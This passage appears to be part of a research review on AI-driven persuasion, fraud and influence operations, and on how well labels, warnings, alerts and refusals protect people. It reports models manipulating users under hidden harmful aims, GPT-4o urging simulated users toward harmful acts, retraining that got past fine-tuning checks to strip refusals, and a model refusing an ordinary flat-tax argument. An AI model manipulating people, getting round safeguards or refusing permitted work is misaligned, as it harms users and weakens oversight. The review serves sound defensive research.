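| AI with human help | 43 to 81 per cent | 56 per cent |

AI went from well behind the experts to level with them, but the click rate for the experts' emails also fell by at least 15 percentage points. The experts presumably hadn't become less skilled. Different participants or different emails probably explain part of the change, so it is safer to compare results within each test. Even those comparisons are imprecise, because only about 25 people received each kind of email in 2024. The true click rate for AI emails in that test could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

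The gap between 12 and 54 per cent reflects tailoring as well as the use of AI, since the AI tailored its emails to the recipient and the control emails were generic. Such tailoring added very little in the political experiments, where voters needed a reason to change their minds. It is easier for tailoring to work in phishing, because the email only has to look like something the recipient might expect to get.

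*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) found a less dramatic result for text messages. In this pilot, 25 people judged messages that GPT-4 or student novices had written for them. They said they would have clicked on 28.0 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 21.3 per cent of the students', but a pilot this small cannot establish a difference of that size. The subject of the message mattered more, as people said they would have clicked on 38 per cent of messages about jobs, 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent of those about social media.

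This evidence supports the argument about cost that OpenAI made in 2023, but it doesn't show that AI has superhuman powers of persuasion. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The AI emails worked no better than an expert's, so the gain over hiring an expert must come from cheaper labour. A click also doesn't guarantee a payment, because a bank's security checks or the victim's second thoughts may still stop it.

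### Trust before the request for money

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal courts someone by text message, often for weeks, before steering them into a fake investment. Trafficked or coerced people who live in guarded compounds do much of this work, keeping up dozens of conversations at once. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) cites insiders who described criminals already using language models. Building trust takes most of the labour and is also the easiest part to automate.

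The study then tested whether an AI posing as a human could build that trust over a week of conversation. Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007). When the partner finally asked them to do something, 46 per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the human.

Agreeing to a request in a study is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how large it is. Still, the result fits the trials of companion chatbots, in which people grew attached to software that wasn't designed to defraud them. It also concerns the attentiveness and patience that a romance scammer mainly needs, whereas most persuasion experiments test how well a model argues.

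Real scammers have begun to automate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators prompted ChatGPT manually to write some material and also ran an automated chatbot. OpenAI called the combination unusual, which suggests that in early 2026 most of the romance scams it caught were still run manually.

### The FBI's first count

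The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to separate complaints that mention AI. In the table, the totals come from coverage of that report by PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the investment figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
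|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2 per cent |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3 per cent |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3 per cent |
| Average loss per complaint | about $20,700 | about $39,900 | |

The average loss is almost twice as high when a complaint mentions AI, but investment scams, rather than AI itself, could explain much of the difference. These scams take unusually large sums, and they account for 71 per cent of losses in complaints that mention AI, compared with 41 per cent of losses overall.

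SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor", and the FBI said that its AI totals may be too low. People often don't report fraud at all, as AARP, the American organisation for older people, says of the $7.7 billion that people aged 60 and over reported losing in 2025, about 60 per cent more than the year before. But embarrassment stops people from reporting every kind of fraud, so the true total is higher than the reported one without AI's share of it necessarily being higher.

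Another reason AI's reported share is probably too low is that victims can't report AI use they didn't notice. An accountant who pays a false invoice after reading a fluent email can't know that a model wrote it. IC3 would count her loss in the $3 billion it lists under business email compromise, with no mention of AI. Its $929 million figure for romance scams has the same problem.

The FBI's figures can also overstate AI's role in fraud. A man who put money into a fake "AI trading system" might well mention AI in his complaint, even if a person talked him into it by phone. And when a criminal did use AI, the loss might have happened anyway. In the 2024 phishing test, 54 in 100 people clicked on AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by skilled human writers, so a criminal who uses AI in place of such a writer gains no extra victims per email. If the criminal would otherwise have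 sent generic spam, AI accounts for 42 of the 54 clicks. The FBI's figures don't separate these cases.

The trend in reported losses gives sceptics some support. Losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if all the losses recorded as AI-related were new that year and caused by AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. Those more worried about AI can reply that this category leaves out most AI-written email.

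### Cloned voices

The FBI's list of AI tools that scammers use also includes cloned voices and fake videos of victims' relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

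The best-known corporate case dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with what looked and sounded like colleagues. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

Family cases are harder to verify. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told US senators in June 2023 about a call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, before a man demanded a ransom. She learned her daughter was safe before paying anything. She believes the caller had cloned her daughter's voice. She may be right, but a terrified parent could also mistake another girl's crying for her own child's.

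Neither case needed much persuasion in the ordinary sense. The deception was about who was speaking, and once listeners believed it, a request was enough. A test of how well a model argues would not measure this danger.

### How propagandists used AI before the 2024 vote

Before generative AI, a large influence operation needed a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about whether the posts had any effect.

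AI lets a smaller team publish more. *Generative Propaganda: Evidence of AI's Impact from a State-Backed Disinformation Campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a slant, and sometimes left the model's notes about the slant in the published text. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause of the increase. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

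The site published most of these articles to look like a working newspaper, so that it could also carry invented stories about Ukraine. One of those stories, a false report that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of Congress repeated it. Estimating how many readers each AI-written article persuaded would therefore not measure whether the articles achieved their main purpose.

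AI can also write the propaganda itself with little loss of quality. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for genuine covert propaganda. However, the participants had agreed to read the material.

### The elections of 2024 and the midterms of 2026

In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in an interview carried by KQED that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. That October, OpenAI published a report on attempts to misuse its models around elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. None of the operations went viral, according to SAN's *OpenAI*.

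Reviews after the votes supported the same conclusion. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI and found no intent to deceive in half of them. These findings rule out the visible flood of deepfakes that many people had predicted. They cover only public content that somebody noticed, so they have little bearing on private conversations with a chatbot.

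Less is known about the US midterms of 3 November 2026, and the assessments from the weeks before the vote are mostly about defences. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, the Trump administration had scaled back federal work against foreign disinformation while Russia, China and Iran kept up their campaigns. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the defenders could adapt as fast as the attackers. Much of the public picture comes from technology companies and independent monitors, whose threat reports are the basis of *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler,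 2026). With fewer officials looking, a quiet election would be weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

Warnings written before a vote can't show what happened in it, so the midterms don't yet count for either side.

### A Russian think tank and seven Iranian journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

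The Russian operation worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It controlled a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, under the name of a woman who didn't exist. The centre hired local people, who wrote most of its material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to make fakes.

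Some of those fakes spread far enough to draw political responses. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a false recording in which a water company employee seemed to reveal plans to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A local newspaper reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

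The Peruvian trick did not need AI and would have worked in 1996 with headed notepaper. That campaign appears to have earned the high rating. If so, the best result OpenAI has recorded for an influence operation owed little to a model's ability to persuade. OpenAI remarked that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

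The Iranians relied on AI much more. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the articles often drew few reactions, and the operation's social media comments drew hardly any.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. In this case AI helped with distribution, which Nimmo had described as the bottleneck, by getting articles past editors at outlets that already had readers.

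Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider sample of nine operations that used Claude. Most of their content got little or no response from real people. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, with almost no visible effect. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had more success with a much smaller operation, because a local FM radio station broadcast his material every day. Across the nine cases, AI-written propaganda reached its widest real audience through state media.

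### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

The *International AI Safety Report* says that conversations with AI measurably change people's beliefs in experiments, and that AI is often at least as effective at this as people without special expertise. It describes the use of AI to influence people outside the laboratory as "documented but not yet widespread". It finds limited systematic evidence that such manipulation is common, or that it works better than what humans write. Only about 1 per cent of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated.

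One reason the report gives for the gap is that people may be more careful in real life, where acting on a wrong belief can be expensive, than in a survey, where a wrong belief has no consequences for them. Yet one of the few real-world outcomes it cites suggests that AI-written text can succeed when money is at stake. Customers' complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation if AI had written them.

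That verdict dates from February 2026, before the FBI's count and the companies' autumn reports. The newer evidence makes "documented" seem too weak a word and weakens the claim that operations using AI never reach anyone, but it adds almost nothing on whether these operations change people's minds. In October, DiResta (2026) still treated that as an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, while accepting that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns.

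### What the record leaves out

AI companies supply much of this evidence, and each sees only part of an operation. Anthropic may see a campaign being prepared in Claude, but it can't see what happens once the material is sent or posted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators spread their work across platforms and sometimes across several companies' models. Developers of open models have no record of how their models are used.

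The companies also report only what they catch. If clumsy campaigns are easier to detect, the published record could consist of failures even while other campaigns succeed. But there may be no undetected successes, and the same reasoning could support almost any level of alarm. The record could also be biased in the opposite direction, because Anthropic publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Some of the detail comes from the propagandists' own progress reports, and OpenAI found that the Russians had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

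The alarmed and the sceptical can therefore both find support in the same campaign. The alarmed read the October report as showing foreign operations breaking through for the first time, with AI behind at least one of them. Sceptics would point to the unwitting researchers, the deceived schools and the radio station, and ask what the model contributed. The sceptics have the stronger argument on propaganda so far, but not on fraud, because a scammer doesn't need a mass audience and in the experiments AI matched or beat the humans it would replace.

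The impact ratings can't settle the dispute because they measure how far content spreads, not what people came to believe. In one of Anthropic's cases, someone cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Anthropic rates operations on a six-category scale, and Category 1, the lowest, is for content that stays within one community on one platform. The operation would have been rated Category 1 even if every contact had believed the impostor, provided the conversations stayed private.

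## Whether labels, warnings and refusals protect people

The simplest protection is to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Altman and Montgomery both asked for this in 2023, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required it since 2 August 2026 for companies whose chatbots interact with the public. The rule costs companies little and is hard to object to, but experiments suggest that disclosure does almost nothing to make AI less persuasive.

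### Labels that identify the AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, and it was new information for many readers, since only 31 per cent of those without a label assumed that an AI had written the message. Yet the AI label changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 points either way.

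These messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can judge without knowing who the writer is. A label might matter more when the writer's identity is part of the argument, as when the AI on Reddit posed as a trauma counsellor.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label that used the EU's badge for AI-generated content. A chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent card beforehand and a banner throughout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points. The label was redundant here because at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

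Neither experiment covers romance scams in which the victim believes the AI is a person. A label should help most there because it would expose the whole lie, but a scammer has no reason to show one.

### Disclosing the goal

An AI label leaves out what the AI has been set up to achieve, so another group in the British experiment saw the same card with more information on it. The card said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and was supposed to keep this aim secret, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions. The shift in this group was 6.3 points, about half as large, and people also reported arguing back in their heads more. EU rules on political advertising already follow this approach by requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience, but the rules don't cover chatbots.

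The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its aim is itself a reason for suspicion. An honest campaign would have no such instructions to disclose, and its chatbot might lose less influence, though the researchers didn't test this. People who saw the full card also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties. A health department that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face the same reaction. The effect of such cards could fade once people see them every day.

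Other studies give less reason to think that labels and warnings protect people. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, it persuaded them almost as well as before, though the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no clear effect on how many people chose a promoted title.

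### General warnings and their cost

A general warning may protect people even if it doesn't reveal the chatbot's particular goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political subject with a model that usually argued against their view. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the model would take had no detectable further effect. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

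The benefit was small in absolute terms. In the pooled results, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a notice someone accepted when installing an app would still work months later.

A warning helped less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt about as much in the right as people who saw no banner and were no more willing to make amends. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit. A banner that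 only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

Warnings also failed to protect people from the biased writing assistants. These assistants and the flattering chatbot may both influence people mainly through what they leave out, which gives a forewarned user nothing to argue against. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

People can also resist good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans truthfully on an economic question, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, beside a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This made the correction 28 per cent less effective. The share who gave up the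 misconception entirely fell from 34 to 22 per cent, and people who had read the message wrote and argued more.

A politician who dislikes what chatbots report about the economy therefore has an easy way to make supporters resist it. Orchinik and Rand's warning was milder and wasn't partisan, but they didn't test whether it also weakens accurate corrections.

### Tools that step in during a conversation

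An alert about a particular message could be more selective than a warning about AI in general. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested such a tool with 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a secret harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used the tool, which works like this:

1. After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the agent could be manipulative.
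2. A tag under each suspect reply names the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. If the user clicks on the reply, the tool highlights the manipulative phrase, explains the tactic and names the hidden incentive it may serve.
4. A summary counts the tactics used so far.

Without the tool, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim. With it, they moved 3.3 points.

But before every reply, the agent wrote down which tactic and incentive it would use, and the tool read this plan instead of having to detect the tactic itself. An independent tool would not have access to a commercial chatbot's plans. When the researchers had a model look for tactics in the text alone, its labels barely matched theirs, and the two researchers who labelled the replies agreed only moderately with each other. The result is best read as an estimate of what near-perfect detection could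 achieve. Some of the benefit may also have come from the opening notice, since no group saw a general warning without the other features.

AI Watchdog puts a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate model reads each exchange, and the dog barks when that model flags one of five patterns, including flattery and favouring a brand. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 150 Americans, in groups of 30. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation using a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them at ten points.

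| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7 per cent |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0 per cent |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3 per cent |
| Live alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7 per cent |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0 per cent |

Only the dismissable alerts made a statistically significant difference compared with no tool. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half the people without a tool chose the praised hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissable alerts. The groups were too small to rank the other versions, but making people write a reply had no visible advantage.

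People in the dismissable group got about 13 alerts on average, four of them for messages that the researchers had meant to be harmless. People could learn to ignore a tool that is wrong this often, or to distrust good advice. The tool also has to read everything a user tells the chatbot, including anything about health or money. In the experiment, this text went to a model that the researchers hosted, though they want future versions to run on the user's device.

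### Why noticing and resisting come apart

Participants in the Watchdog experiment could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Four in five never flagged any of the scripted messages, and the alerts didn't measurably increase flagging. People with alerts also didn't report more manipulation afterwards, even though those who could dismiss the alerts followed fewer of the manipulative suggestions. The flattery experiment had the opposite result. People thought less of the chatbot, but it influenced them about as much. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier research in which disclosure also changed people's opinions of AI content more readily than what they selected or shared.

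A person can notice manipulation without resisting it, or resist without noticing, because noticing is a judgement about the speaker and resisting is a decision about the subject. A traveller may realise that a chatbot is pushing a hotel and book it anyway because she likes the look of it and doesn't know a better one. Another may pause at an alert, check the ratings and choose the rival hotel without considering the chatbot's motives. Even when DISARM pointed out the tactics, users disputed the agent's advice in 28 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in under 5 per cent.

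Researchers therefore need to measure both outcomes. If they had asked only what people thought of the chatbot, the flattery banner would have looked like a success and the Watchdog alerts like a failure. Flags are also a crude measure, since someone busy planning a trip may notice a trick and not bother to report it.

### Which requests models refuse

Labels and alerts still require users to resist manipulation themselves, an effort they would be spared if the model refused to manipulate. In an early test called PersuSafety, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, with another model playing the target. Their paper, *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks and Mistral 7B accepted most. But when Claude did accept a task, it used unethical tactics heavily. Comparisons of the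 models' tactics are rough, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the counting, and only in the tasks each model had accepted.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user to commit or support seriously harmful acts in 59 of 100 cases, but refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. The model's safety training evidently covered persuasion much less well than practical assistance.

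OpenAI and Anthropic have since closed much of this gap, but Gemini 3 Pro still complied with almost every request in the same team's February 2026 test. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but someone still has to test whether the safeguards work.

These tests also focus on obviously improper requests. An instruction to sell one novel instead of another looks like ordinary business, and the models in the book experiment carried it out very effectively.

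### Retrained models and honest advocates

Further training can remove most of a model's refusals. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, getting past the company's checks on training data. The model had refused between 9 and 39 per cent of harmful persuasion requests, depending on the subject. After the retraining, it refused at most 2 per cent.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which has no such checks to get past, and the developer can't take the copies back. Retraining requires some skill and hardware, which will deter casual users. But a propagandist doesn't need the best model, since Hackenburg's team made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. Refusals by leading models can make manipulation less convenient, but nobody has measured how many fraudsters or propagandists give up when a model refuses.

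Stricter refusals also affect honest users, because honest and dishonest users can make the same request. "Help me persuade my father to stop taking these tablets" might come from someone who sells herbal cures, or from a daughter whose father's doctor has told him to stop.

The supplement to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that GPT-5.6-terra refused, in five of ten trial runs, to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It complied every time when the wording was softened to "some lower-income individuals may pay more tax". A flat tax is an ordinary political position, but the model accepted instructions to hide its persuasive aim from the user, which is much closer to manipulation. A policy that targeted concealment and invented evidence would be fairer to honest advocates than one that targeted unpopular causes, though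 a request often doesn't show what the user will conceal.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) measures the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, for unsafe requests in general. Adding a safety prompt to a model raised its refusals of harmful requests from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent, but also raised refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 suspicious-looking requests were really harmful, the prompt would block about 10 more harmful requests and about 100 more harmless ones. Fine-tuning the model instead kept wrongful refusals below 10 per cent, so developers may be able to avoid some of them.

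### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Evidence | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Outsiders who pass a chatbot off as a person | No detectable effect on persuasion by text or chat; untested on romance scams | Very low |
| Disclosing the goal or sponsor | A company's hidden aim, if it discloses honestly | Halved persuasion in one political experiment; little effect on shopping | Honest campaigns lose influence and goodwill |
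| General warning | Misuse and hidden aims | Roughly halved political persuasion; no clear effect on the influence of flattery | May weaken accurate corrections |
| Live alerts | All three, including side effects of training | Large effect with access to the AI's plan; one small trial without it; no long-term test | False alarms, interruptions and loss of privacy |
| Refusals | Misuse and some hidden aims | Vary widely by model; retraining removes them; effect on real campaigns untested | Blocked advocacy and health advice |

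Side effects of training are the hardest to address from outside the model, because there is no sponsor to name and no malicious request to refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model, for example by having it ask about a quarrel before taking the user's side. They didn't test this, and companies may be slow to try it if their users prefer flattery.
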